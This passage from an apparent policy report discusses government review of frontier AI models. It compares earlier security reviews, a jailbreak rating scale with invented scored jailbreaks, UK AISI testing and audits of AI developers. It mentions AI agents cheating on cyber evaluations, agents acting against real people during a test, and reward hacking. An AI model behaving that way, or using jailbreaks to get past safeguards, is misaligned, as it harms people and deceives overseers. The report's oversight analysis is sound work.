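It would help if every department that holds such powers signed the protocol. In the invented example of the previous section, the developer joined a review only if its chance of a later restriction was below 4%. Suppose that without any promise the chance is 10%, of which 7 percentage points come from the Commerce Department, 2 from the Pentagon and 1 from everyone else. CAISI's signature alone changes nothing, because CAISI can't restrict a model. Let *q* be the probability that the departments that sign keep their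 word. If only the Commerce Secretary signs, the chance of a restriction is

10% − 7% × *q*,

which is below 4% only if *q* is above 86%. If the Pentagon signs as well, the chance is

10% − 9% × *q*,

and *q* only has to be above 67%. The developer can join with less trust in the government because the promise covers more of the risk. (The calculation is a little generous, since even a department that keeps its word can restrict a model that meets the criteria.)

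A joint promise may also be easier to defend in court. In *Massachusetts Fair Share*, one agency rejected a grant application that it and a partner agency had jointly approved, subject to conditions. According to Lexplug's summary, the court held that the agency had broken the programme's rules by acting alone, and counted the two agencies' memorandum of agreement among the relevant documents. That programme aimed to prevent urban crime, though, and a judge would probably give officials more freedom on national security.

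A single point of contact would spare developers contradictory requests only if other officials agreed to use it. CAISI has officially had that role since 2025, but two White House offices and two cabinet secretaries still dealt with OpenAI over GPT-5.6.

If BIS had to name the criterion behind each restriction, Congress and other developers could more easily see when it had broken its promise to follow the published list. Breaking that promise could discourage companies from submitting their models, which the government wants them to keep doing. This risk deters officials less when they care more about punishing one company than about keeping the others in the programme.

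The emergency track also makes the promise more believable. A promise never to use export controls on an AI model would not be credible, because a later model could be dangerous enough to need them. A promise to ask for a 72-hour pause first is much easier to keep during a crisis. Officials might start to treat ordinary disagreements as emergencies, but the Atlantic Council's proposal would make this harder to hide by requiring the executive branch to send its written finding to the relevant committees of Congress within 48 hours. An administration that wanted developers to trust it could start sending its findings to Congress without waiting for a law.

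## Earlier national-security and research reviews that published their rules

Three other American security and research reviews have public rules and are useful comparisons for the federal framework. One checks the foreign owners of telecommunications companies for spying risks, another decides whether the government will reveal software flaws it has found, and the third decides whether to fund experiments that could make a virus more dangerous. All three started without a statute written for them. Outsiders complained about each one before officials published its rules, and some of their complaints remained afterward.

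### Foreign owners of telecommunications companies

A company needs a licence from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to carry calls or data between the United States and other countries. If the company has significant foreign owners, the FCC asks the executive branch whether they pose a security risk. The Justice, Homeland Security and Defense departments, known informally as "Team Telecom" (FCC, 2020), did most of this checking.

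The team could not refuse a licence, but the FCC normally waited for its answer, so the team could block an application by not finishing its review. The law firm Locke Lord (2020) describes a body without official rules, timelines or public leadership, which critics accused of taking far too long. In an extreme case, the state-owned carrier China Mobile applied in 2011, and the executive branch did not recommend a refusal until 2018.

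In 2016 the FCC proposed a time limit with a single 90-day extension. Its proceeding was still open in April 2020, according to Pillsbury's *Executive Order Establishes New Committee to Review Foreign Investment in Communications Companies* (2020). That month President Trump signed Executive Order 13913, which turned the team into a formal committee chaired by the Attorney General.

The committee has 120 days for an initial review. It can take another 90 days for a secondary assessment if it finds a risk that its standard conditions cannot address. The FCC adopted the same periods in its rules later that year, as the law firm Wiley reports in *FCC Unanimously Approves Initial Phase of Team Telecom Modernization*. The Department of Justice says that complex cases in which the agencies disagree may get some extra time.

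The White House's *Establishing the Committee for the Assessment of Foreign Participation* (2020) defines the standard conditions as those the committee's members and advisers agree on, but does not list them. An applicant still knows that a case goes to the longer stage if it poses a risk the standard conditions do not cover.

The weak point is that the 120 days begin only when the chair decides that the applicant has answered every question completely. The law firm HWG (2020) warned that the order puts no time limit on the questions, so the deadlines "could prove meaningless in practice". If the committee sends three rounds of questions and each takes 60 days to answer and check, the 120 days start after day 180, and the committee can finish on day 390 without missing a deadline.

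If the clock ran from the day of filing, a company could send vague answers and wait for the time to run out. Wiley's *President Creates Regime for Federal Review of Foreign Telecom Transactions* points out that the rule encourages applicants to cooperate.

A standard questionnaire reduces the problem while keeping the incentive. The FCC adopted one on September 30, 2021 (FCC, 2021). Mayer Brown's *US FCC Approves and Makes Public Questions to Streamline Team Telecom* (2021) explains that applicants would answer it before or when they filed, instead of waiting for the committee to write to them. A company can also learn from the questionnaire which facts about its owners and systems the government cares about, perhaps before it has chosen its investors.

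But the questionnaire took effect only on August 23, 2024, almost three years after the FCC adopted it. Wiley's *Standard Team Telecom Questions Take Effect, Completing FCC's Modernization Effort* (2024) attributes the delay to the Paperwork Reduction Act, which requires the Office of Management and Budget to approve many of the forms agencies ask people to fill in.

It is hard to say how much faster the reviews became, because neither the FCC nor the committee appears to have published average times for the years before and after 2020. An average could also mislead if it left out the time applicants spent completing their answers. If the committee reported an average of 110 days from complete answers, but applicants typically needed 200 days to complete them, the typical company would have waited 310 days.

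The committee can also use classified intelligence, so an applicant can know the questions and the deadline without ever learning why it failed. The order also lets the committee review existing licences.

### Software flaws that the government finds

When the NSA discovers a flaw in widely used software, it can tell the maker or keep quiet and use the flaw for spying. If it keeps quiet, everyone who uses the software stays exposed to anyone else who finds the flaw. The Obama administration set up the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) to make this choice. ("Equities" are the competing interests of the agencies.)

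For years the public knew little about how the process worked. Critics said the government was hoarding flaws, and their case became much stronger when the government lost control of some classified hacking tools, which attackers then used in large cyberattacks around the world. The White House released a charter for the process on November 15, 2017, during Trump's first term. The Washington Times (2017) called it the first public explanation of the process.

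The White House's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* names ten departments and agencies with a seat on the board that decides, including the Treasury, the Commerce Department and the CIA. It also sets out the steps:

1. An agency that finds a flaw submits it with a recommendation. The NSA, which acts as secretariat, tells the other agencies within one business day.
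2. Agencies with an interest have five business days to agree or object.
3. If one objects, experts from the agencies meet within seven business days to look for a compromise.
4. If they fail, the board decides, by majority vote if necessary. An agency that loses can appeal to the White House.

The steps before a case reaches the board add up to 13 business days. If the government decides to disclose a flaw, it should tell the maker within another seven business days where possible. If it keeps the flaw secret, the board reviews the decision every year.

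Under the charter, agencies must consider how many people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, how much damage it could do and whether the maker can fix it. They must balance these against the flaw's value for intelligence and law enforcement, and also consider relations with companies and foreign governments. The charter gives these factors no weights, so two officials could apply it honestly to the same flaw and disagree.

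The flaws the government keeps stay secret, since it could not use them otherwise. The charter also exempts flaws covered by agreements with partners or connected with sensitive operations. Outsiders cannot tell how often agencies use these exceptions.

For years, the government also published no count of results. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence later reported that the government disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, including 10 that it had already considered in earlier years. The annual second look therefore seems to change some decisions. But the office did not say how many flaws the government kept secret, so readers cannot calculate what share it disclosed.

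An official quoted in FCW's *White House goes public with bug disclosure policy* (2017) said the government had "given up some really exquisite capabilities" by disclosing flaws. That may be true, but outsiders can't check it. The charter did at least give advocacy groups a procedure to criticise. New America's Open Technology Institute, which had campaigned against what it called a highly secretive process, welcomed the charter in *OTI's Statement on the Vulnerabilities Equities Process Charter* (2017).

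### Experiments that could make viruses more dangerous

In 2012, scientists published two experiments that made a deadly bird flu transmissible between mammals. They wanted to learn which mutations to watch for in nature, but an accident with such a virus could start a pandemic. In 2014, staff at federal laboratories mishandled live anthrax and found forgotten vials of smallpox. That autumn, the government paused funding for experiments expected to make influenza and two kinds of coronavirus more dangerous, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) identified 21 affected projects.

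The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued a framework for funding such work in December 2017. It covered pathogens that were likely both highly transmissible and highly virulent, and whose transmissibility or virulence had been enhanced. It excluded surveillance, vaccine production and viruses found in nature.

If a funding agency such as NIH reasonably anticipated that a proposal would create, transfer or use such a pathogen, it had to refer the proposal to a review group in the department. The group applied eight published criteria. For example, there had to be no safer, equally effective way to answer the same question, and the laboratory had to show that it could respond to an accident. The group then advised the agency, which was free to reject the advice.

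A scientist could read the coverage criterion, the decision criteria and the procedure before designing an experiment, whereas AI developers have officially been told much less. Writing soon after the release, Klotz and Koblentz thought the principles were reasonable but the review process needed strengthening.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, came to a similar conclusion five years later. Its report *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) found that the framework gave no standard for "reasonably anticipated", the words that decided whether a proposal went to the group. One expert told the auditors that some people might take the phrase to mean more likely than not, while others might take it to mean certain. A proposal with a 70% chance of producing a dangerous virus would go to the group under the first reading but not the second.

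The framework pointed readers to an advisory report for examples, but these mostly repeated the definition. NIH officials said the criteria were clear enough. Yet the NIH institute that funds most of this research had written its own guidance, which told staff to refer a proposal when in doubt. HHS officials acknowledged that more clarity would help.

GAO also objected to the secrecy around the reviewers. The framework listed the disciplines the group needed, such as biosafety, law and ethics, but HHS did not disclose the members' qualifications. Officials said staff had received threats over their supposed involvement in this research, which is a serious reason to withhold names but a weaker one to withhold qualifications. The secrecy kept even the auditors from judging whether the group had the right expertise.

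HHS did not explain how the group applied the eight criteria either, because officials wanted to protect applicants' ideas and let reviewers speak frankly. They then told GAO that the group judges a laboratory's capacity partly by its safety record. Knowing this would help applicants without helping anyone steal their ideas. GAO thought HHS could publish this kind of information without harming the reviews.

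By September 2022, almost five years after the framework came out, the group had reviewed three proposals. It approved two flu projects that had been subject to the 2014 pause and accepted a third on condition of extra precautions, and the researchers on the third then switched to a safer method. NIH followed the group's advice on the two projects that went ahead. The review changed what scientists did, but three cases are too few to show whether it caught most of the dangerous work or very little of it.

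One grant shows how a prediction can go wrong. NIH decided that a study of bat coronaviruses fell outside the framework because nobody had shown that the viruses infected humans, and officials did not expect the experiments to make the viruses more dangerous. In the second year, the researchers reported that they had combined parts of different viruses. NIH then made it a condition of the grant that they stop if the new viruses grew faster than a set limit.

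Outsiders could also criticize the definition because it was public. The Washington Examiner's *Advisers call for greater NIH oversight of pathogens including coronavirus* describes a draft report in which the government's biosecurity advisers warned that the definition was too narrow, since a pathogen can cause a pandemic without being both highly transmissible and highly virulent. GAO's two recommendations on the framework, to define the key term and explain how reviews work, were still open in March 2025.

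### The policies that replaced the framework

A broader policy issued in May 2024 was meant to fix much of this. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist and longtime critic of the old rules, told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) that the new policy was clearer and more specific, and he gave it an A minus. But he was disappointed that the public would still not get detailed information about risky projects.

The policy was due to start on May 6, 2025. On May 5, Trump ordered the White House science office to revise or replace it within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. Universities had already prepared for the rules and now had to set them aside. The deadline passed in September without a replacement. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for NIH, told Reason (2025) that he saw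 no practical reason for missing it.

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* came out on July 20, 2026, more than ten months late. It forbids federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning experiments that give a biological agent certain harmful properties and could have serious consequences for society. If an experiment only has the potential to do this, an agency can fund it after a new independent body has reviewed it.

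The policy addresses GAO's concerns about the reviewers fairly well. The review body must name its members, confirm that they have no conflicts of interest and publish an annual report on its recommendations. Its target is to finish a review within 90 days of receiving the review materials "to the extent practicable", or within 30 if the review is urgent.

The definitions are only a partial improvement. An experiment has the "potential" for a bad outcome if experts would expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood". The outcome need not be certain, but it doesn't count if experts would call it possible but highly unlikely. However, the policy forbids research with a "substantial risk" of the same outcome, and it doesn't define that phrase. If experts give an experiment a 10% chance of making a virus spread more easily, that chance is surely non-trivial, so a review seems necessary. If 10% is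 also substantial, the government can't fund the experiment at all.

Scientists who fail to recognise and report forbidden research can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. HHS promises a "single, clear standard" in *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a summary by ASPR, its preparedness office. Lipsitch disagrees, saying in a press report excerpted in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* that the possible ways of applying the policy range from "too permissive to too restrictive". RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) urges agencies to add defined, objective criteria.

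The review body, which has to write its own criteria, was due by October 18, 2026, but had shown no public sign of existing by early December. The policy sets two deadlines for the agencies' guidance, November 17 in one section and January 16, 2027 in another. An earlier suspension of funding stays in force until both the guidance and the body exist. About 40 projects that agencies paused in 2025 were still on hold in September 2026, roughly half of them on tuberculosis, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese account of the dispute. Tuberculosis is an unusual focus for a pandemic policy because it spreads slowly and doctors can treat it.

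### What an AI review can borrow

The VEP charter is the best evidence that officials could publish the federal framework. It covers secrets at least as sensitive as the results of an AI test, and the NSA has a central role in both programmes. The White House protected the individual flaws but published who takes part, the steps they follow and the factors they consider. After nine years, there is no public evidence that publishing the charter helped a foreign intelligence service. The charter is a weaker precedent for publishing a precise threshold, because it doesn't contain one.

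Team Telecom shows why a 30-day limit needs a fixed starting point. If the agencies started counting only once they considered a developer's submission complete, they could ask questions for months and still claim to have met the limit. A published list of what to submit would help, as would a date after which new questions no longer pause the count. The government could still extend a review when a developer withholds something on the list.

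The questionnaire could be delayed, as the FCC's was. The Paperwork Reduction Act generally applies when an agency asks ten or more people or companies the same questions. It might not cover a form for five large labs, but it probably would cover one for every developer of a capable model. An agency that wanted a common form in 2027 would therefore do well to ask for approval now.

"State-of-the-art" could prove as open to interpretation in AI reviews as "reasonably anticipated" was in pathogen reviews. Officials who have to apply the phrase to each new model will eventually develop a working interpretation, as the NIH institute did. They should publish that interpretation, with examples of real or invented models that qualify and models that don't. Examples that only restate the definition, like those in the pathogen framework, would not help.

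GAO's complaint about reviewers also applies to CAISI. Without naming anyone, the centre could state how many specialists in cybersecurity, biology and machine learning worked on a review. A developer that received a surprising finding could then judge whether the team was likely to have understood its model.

The paused tuberculosis projects show the risk of changing rules too early. The government withdrew one policy before its replacement was ready, and for more than a year researchers could not satisfy either. If officials revise the AI framework, they should keep the old edition in force until the new tests, forms and reviewers are in place. An emergency exception would be reasonable if it ends on a fixed date.

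### Pace, staffing and models already in use

The telecommunications deadlines are much too long for AI. If a 210-day review had begun when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, it would have ended on November 3. By then Anthropic had released Mythos 5 and OpenAI had released GPT-5.6, so the reviewers would have judged an outdated model. The VEP's intervals of one, five and seven business days are a better guide, since government agencies have at least promised to discuss secret, technical and urgent questions that quickly.

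Questions about foreign ownership also go out of date slowly. Most of what the FCC asked in 2021 is still useful to ask in 2026, whereas a hacking test from 2021 would be useless. The pathogen policy requires a review of its text at least every four years, which is probably sensible for biology but far too slow for AI tests.

A government that publishes a deadline also needs enough staff to meet it. If a testing team can examine two models at a time, for 30 days each, and three developers submit models in the same week, the third developer waits 30 days and its review takes 60 days in total. This could easily happen, since Anthropic and OpenAI launched models of similar capability 17 days apart in June 2026. The government would then have to hire more testers, run shorter tests or publish a rule for who goes first.

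An AI agency may also struggle to find independent testers. Many people who understand the newest models work, or used to work, for the companies that build them. A strict version of the conflict-of-interest rule in the 2026 pathogen policy would exclude much of the available talent. AI agencies might have to accept some former employees and keep them away from their old employers' models.

AI reviewers have an easier job than biology reviewers in one respect, because a developer can give the agency a finished model to test repeatedly. A biologist's proposal describes an experiment that nobody has done, so the reviewers have to predict the outcome, and words like "reasonably anticipated" are hard to avoid. A government has less of an excuse for vague language when it can test the model it is reviewing.

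The comparison with pathogens no longer holds once a model is on sale. If NIH refuses a grant, the only loss is the knowledge the experiment might have produced, but when the Commerce Department withdraws a model that millions of people use, the withdrawal itself does harm, as the Fable 5 directive did. The harm from wrongly withdrawing a model is therefore closer to the harm from wrongly leaving it on sale, so a rule of refusing whenever in doubt, which may be right for a new flu virus, is much harder to justify.

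The VEP comes closest to this situation because it deals with flaws in products that people already depend on. Officials tell the maker privately so that it can prepare a fix before attackers learn of the flaw. They could treat a jailbreak in a popular model the same way. A developer can often add a filter to its own servers within hours, while a software company has to wait for customers to install an update. Developers of open-weight models don't have this advantage.

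## Criteria written by standards bodies, institutes and auditors

Officials who want published criteria for AI reviews could borrow some of them from existing work. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that four large developers founded in 2023, released version 1.0 of a scale for rating jailbreaks. UK AISI publishes its test methods, California requires developers to publish their safety rules, and the largest American developers have agreed to outside audits. An agency would still have to decide which findings justify delaying a model.

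### The Jailbreak Rating Framework

The Forum's scale resembles the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams have long used to rate software flaws. The Forum's scale covers jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, and raters score each one from 0 to 3 on four dimensions, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*.

| Dimension | A score of 0 | A score of 3 |
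|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker gets nothing that existing models or tools don't already offer | The model attacks about as well as it would with no safeguards |
| Capability scope | The technique works for one action or target and can't be adapted | It works without redesign for at least two unrelated kinds of attack |
| Ease of deployment | A skilled person has to steer the model | A novice can run an automated attack with little effort |
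| Ease of discovery | Finding it takes a lot of computing, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up and use it |

Capability gain and scope measure severity, while deployment and discovery measure likelihood. The rater adds the severity and likelihood scores to reach a final rating from low to critical.

Capability gain also acts as a floor and a ceiling for the rest, because a plain sum could rank a useless jailbreak well above a dangerous one. Suppose any novice can find a certain jailbreak online and use it for every kind of attack, but the model is no better at hacking than free tools. It scores 0 for capability gain and 3 on each of the other criteria, a total of 9 out of 12. Suppose instead that an expert, after weeks of expensive searching, gets the world's best hacking model to work at full strength on one family of attacks. That jailbreak might score 3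 for capability gain and 1, 1 and 0 on the others, a total of 5. The ceiling keeps the first jailbreak at the bottom whatever its other scores, and the floor presumably keeps the second from dropping too low.

When a jailbreak scores zero, the Forum still expects the developer to handle it through its usage policies and ordinary security ratings.

The draft scale that Anthropic published after the Fable 5 suspension works similarly. A zero for capability gain ends the scoring. Otherwise the four scores produce a provisional level, which assessors may never lower but may raise if, for example, the developer has no quick way to fix the problem. This is sensible for safety but makes the result harder to predict, since a developer can calculate only the lowest rating it might get.

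### Scoring two invented jailbreaks

Suppose a researcher spends three weeks getting a model to write a working exploit for one brand of office printer. She has to correct the model repeatedly, and the technique fails on everything else. Two widely available models get most of the way to the same exploit.

In the second case, a single paragraph placed before any request makes a model look for vulnerabilities and write malware almost as well as it would without safeguards. A security firm found the paragraph through a costly automated search and has told only the developer about it.

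Two careful raters might score them like this:

| | Printer, rater A | Printer, rater B | Paragraph, rater A | Paragraph, rater B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Capability scope | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Ease of deployment | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Ease of discovery | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Sum | 1 | 3 | 9 | 8 |

Both raters consider the paragraph far more serious, so the scale separates the two cases well. Their most important disagreement is over the printer. Rater A scores capability gain as 0 because a competent attacker could finish what the other models started. Rater B counts only finished exploits as alternatives, so she sees a small gain. If an agency could act only on jailbreaks with some capability gain, the choice between 0 and 1 would determine whether it could act. The argument over Fable 5 was largely about capability gain.

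Raters could also disagree about scope. The Forum treats finding vulnerabilities and writing malware as unrelated kinds of attack, but it is less clear whether finding a flaw and then writing an exploit for it counts as two kinds of attack or two steps of one.

Ratings also need a date, because they can change even when the model and the technique haven't. If someone posts the paragraph on a public forum, its discovery score becomes 3 and rater A's total rises from 9 to 12. An agency might therefore have to rate the same jailbreak again within days.

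Officials could reduce these disagreements by having two people score each jailbreak separately and by publishing scored examples. They would also have to attach consequences to the ratings. The US government did this with CVSS in 2019, when CISA ordered federal civilian agencies to fix critical flaws in their internet-facing systems within 15 days of detection and high-severity flaws within 30. Two years later CISA added a catalogue of flaws that attackers were already using, because attackers may exploit a moderate flaw widely and never use a severe one.

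Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* looks for lessons in CVSS and in two systems that security teams now use alongside it. EPSS estimates the chance that someone will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days, and SSVC leads the user through a few questions to a recommended action. An AI agency needs criteria that likewise end in an action, such as a rule that a critical rating justifies a 72-hour pause and a medium rating justifies only a request for a fix.

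It should probably not base that rule on version 1.0, because the Forum is taking comments until December 21 and advises against relying on the framework in the meantime. Before then, officials could score past jailbreaks, including the Amazon one, and tell the Forum where their raters disagreed.

### Companies that write their own scale

According to Business Standard, the Forum's members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, so the companies behind the scale also build the models it will be used to rate. They know more about jailbreaks than almost anyone else, and a common scale is better than each company using its own, but they all have an interest in low scores.

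That interest matters most in the choice of baseline for capability gain. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) called this choice an open question, and it can change a score from 3 to 0. If the baseline includes everything an attacker can get from other models, even by jailbreaking them, the developer with the weakest safeguards lowers every other developer's ratings.

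A jailbreak of a well-defended model could easily score close to zero because another model is poorly defended. In July 2026, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, reported that the same attacks produced hundreds of reliable jailbreaks in two of four frontier models and none in the other two. If one of the poorly defended models were as good at hacking as the well-defended ones, a new jailbreak of a well-defended model would add little to what attackers already had. Its near-zero score would accurately reflect the added danger that day, but it would give the careful developer less reason to stay careful.

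An agency can avoid this by setting the baseline itself. It could include tools and models that anyone can use as intended, and exclude anything an attacker can get only by breaking another company's safeguards. Each developer would then remain responsible for its own safeguards.

### What UK AISI publishes

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) already does much of what critics want from CAISI. Its *Updates on AISI's work* lists evaluations of named models along with the software and research behind them. In 2024 it released its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use. In June 2026 it published parts of the rest of its toolkit as an Engineering Playbook, which it calls a snapshot that it will update as its methods change. In July it published a joint assessment with CAISI of the Chinese model Kimi K3, about a month after officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its own evaluations.

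Some of these posts would help a developer predict a result. The institute found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so a company should check its own test records for cheating. Another of the institute's free tools, optstop, runs a test until the estimate is precise enough, a practical way to limit sampling error.

The AI Security Institute also publishes its failures. After its agents acted against real people during a cyber test in the summer, it paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes what it changed before resuming most of its work around October 1. The institute tightened control of internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran, and reconsidered how it designs them. A developer can read this before handing over its most valuable model. A 30-day review could expire during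 such a pause, so an agency with a fixed deadline should say in advance whether a pause extends it.

A company can therefore learn a good deal about how UK AISI will test its model, but the institute has no passing score. Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* points out that the institute does not approve or ban models. If the institute reports that a model completed a simulated attack in 6 of 10 attempts, that result does not automatically trigger any action. A US agency could use the same test, but it would have to choose and defend its own pass mark.

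The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published on October 12, 2026, says rapid progress has outpaced several of the practices that companies use to manage risk, and that risks now appear earlier, while a model is still in development. The institute plans to work out better practices with developers and others. These could later inform formal standards, but the institute is "not seeking to mandate requirements".

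The institute is well placed to do this because it has tested models from several companies and sells none of its own. American officials could refer to the finished practices, as they might to the Forum's scale. However, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, stress that the institute has no legal power to demand a model and relies on the labs' goodwill. It may therefore hesitate to recommend a practice the labs would hate, though its record of publishing embarrassing results suggests that it can be fairly tough.

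### Audits under the White House accord

Six American companies promised in September to let outsiders check their safety work. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, each agreed to four layers of control:

1. internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking other systems;
2. an internal team that checks whether the controls work;
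3. an independent external auditor or evaluator that checks the same thing;
4. an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

An audit normally compares what a company does with a standard, but the accord does not provide one. Its auditors are to assess whether controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what its controls are intended to do. Suppose a company searches its logs once a month for signs that a model has broken into another system. An auditor could confirm that it does this, and the company would pass, even if a daily search would have caught a break-in four weeks sooner.

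Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the document creates no common government-appointed auditor and specifies no single testing method. The companies are to meet regularly to work out standards and best practices. Under their December timetable, the auditors will start work about a month before the minimum standards are due, so at first they will have no common criteria to apply. This order may be reasonable, since the auditors could help draft the criteria, but the first reports will be hard to compare.

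The accord also states that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*.

### Embedded evaluators

Anthropic and OpenAI have promised closer access than an ordinary audit provides. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the company would embed third-party evaluators. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman pledged OpenAI would do the same.

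An evaluator who works inside a lab could see problems during training, months before the company submits a finished model to the government. The evaluator could also check whether the company's own tests are sound, which costs much less than repeating them. OpenAI already uses outsiders to review its methods and to run independent evaluations. CAISI has a $10 million budget and might get more from one good methodology review than from a week of its own testing.

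The promises don't specify what an embedded evaluator may do with a bad finding. The evaluator might be allowed to tell the board, the government or the public, or might have signed an agreement not to tell anyone. A federal review could use the evaluator's work only if the contract allowed the evaluator to send findings to the agency without the company editing them.

Developers are also helping to write the criteria for evaluators. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends ways to design tests of a model's capabilities and safeguards. The company hopes these recommendations will inform emerging standards. The advice may well be good, since OpenAI has seen many outside tests go wrong, but an agency should still ask evaluators what they would add, particularly about access and publication.

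### California's approach

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish their own criteria in a framework. The framework must explain how the developer identifies catastrophic risks, which thresholds it uses, how it employs outside assessors, and how it incorporates national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". The state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million if a developer makes a materially false statement about following its framework.

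The Forum's scale could gain legal weight this way before any federal agency adopts it. If a company commits in its framework to fixing every critical-rated jailbreak within three days, and then falsely claims to have done so, it risks a penalty in California.

A federal reviewer could also hold each developer to its own framework. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) reports that every member firm has published a framework that treats advanced cyber threats as a key risk, but notes that thresholds for these threats are hard to set. Each company would know the rule in advance because it wrote it. But if one lab promised to hold back any model that succeeds in 40% of a set of attacks and another set its limit at 60%, the reviewer wouldblock a model that succeeds in 50% at the first lab and allow it at the second. The stricter lab would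 be penalized for its caution and would probably write a vaguer framework next time.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) assesses 12 of these frameworks against 65 weighted criteria to determine what each commits its company to do. An agency could use such a comparison to set a minimum that every framework must meet, so that a developer could be stricter than the others but not much laxer.

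*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains the reasoning behind SB 53. Because companies hold much of the expertise, the state trusts them to design their safety practices and publish the evidence, while public bodies check their claims. The report presents this as a way to gather evidence before legislators commit to detailed rules. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

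The Carnegie report also lists questions California still has to answer, such as which companies the law should cover and how detailed the frameworks must be. A federal agency that copied the law today would have to answer them too. The report says California needs to strengthen its evaluation capacity, which matters because "trust but verify" requires someone who can do the checking.

Other California proposals deal with auditors. AB 1405, introduced in 2025, provides for a public register of AI auditors and a way to report misconduct. SB 813, as introduced that year, would have let private bodies certify models under state supervision and given developers of certified models some protection in court. A federal programme could create a similar register without the legal protection. An agency could then choose from a list of qualified auditors, and developers would know which ones the agency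 was likely to accept.

### Who picks and pays the auditor, and who can shut it out

An auditor that depends on the company it audits has a reason to be gentle. Suppose an auditor earns $3 million a year from one lab and expects to keep the contract for five years, so the relationship is worth $15 million. If a harsh report makes dismissal 20 percentage points more likely, writing it costs the auditor

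0.2 × $15 million = $3 million,

or a full year's fee. (The figures are invented.) The accord has only six signatories, so an auditor that lost one could not easily replace it.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that auditors report less truthfully when the companies they audit choose and pay them, and that better rules help. Factories there hired their own pollution auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tried another system on a random group of factories. They assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement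 came from the change in payment alone.

The six signatories could copy this without a statute by paying into a common fund and letting CAISI draw auditors from a list. A weaker option is for the board committee to appoint the auditor, as audit committees at listed American companies already appoint financial auditors. Under the accord, the committee receives the auditor's reports, but the accord's four layers don't specify who hires the auditor.

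Some evaluators are trying to solve the problem themselves. Gray Swan (2026), a security company that also does private evaluations for AI labs, launched a public tracker of model risks on December 1. It says it funds the public tests itself, keeps full editorial control and has a published policy on conflicts of interest. Nvidia, which signed the accord, helped develop 12 of the tracker's 17 benchmarks. In the first results on reward hacking, in which a model games a test without doing the task, models from Anthropic and OpenAI did best. Because Gray Swan has customers in the industry, its results will always face questions about bias. That doesn't mean they are biased, and sceptics can check them against the underlying data, which Gray Swan publishes.

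Auditors need access to a model for their independence to be of much use. In September 2026 Anthropic did not give UK AISI access to Mythos 5.1, the first time it had left the institute out of pre-release testing. Later that month the White House reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold Claude Opus 5.5 and two GPT-6 models from the institute until American officials had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, which relays a Politico report. A senior US official called this "our policy with every new frontier model".

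By October the institute was testing the latest models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* quotes the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, as saying that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

Either the developer or its government can shut out an evaluator, which weakens any plan to rely on foreign test results. If CAISI expected to save time by reusing UK AISI's findings, a request from another American office could leave it without them. An agreement could require whoever withdraws access to give written notice and a reason. It could also let the evaluator announce that it had not tested the model, so that customers did not assume it had passed.

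### Adopting an outside standard

American agencies often use private standards, such as those for fire safety and electrical equipment. The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 requires them to use technical standards from voluntary consensus bodies unless this would be unlawful or impractical. The White House budget office explains how to follow the law in Circular A-119. Under the circular, a consensus body must be open to interested parties, balance their interests, follow fair procedures and hear appeals. It must also seek general agreement, though not necessarily unanimity.

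The Frontier Model Forum would probably not qualify as a voluntary consensus standards body under OMB Circular A-119, because its members are all AI developers. A hospital or a security researcher can comment on the jailbreak scale but can't vote on it. However, the circular does not forbid agencies from using other private standards, especially when no suitable consensus standard exists. CAISI could consult experienced colleagues at its parent agency, NIST, which coordinates federal policy on standards.

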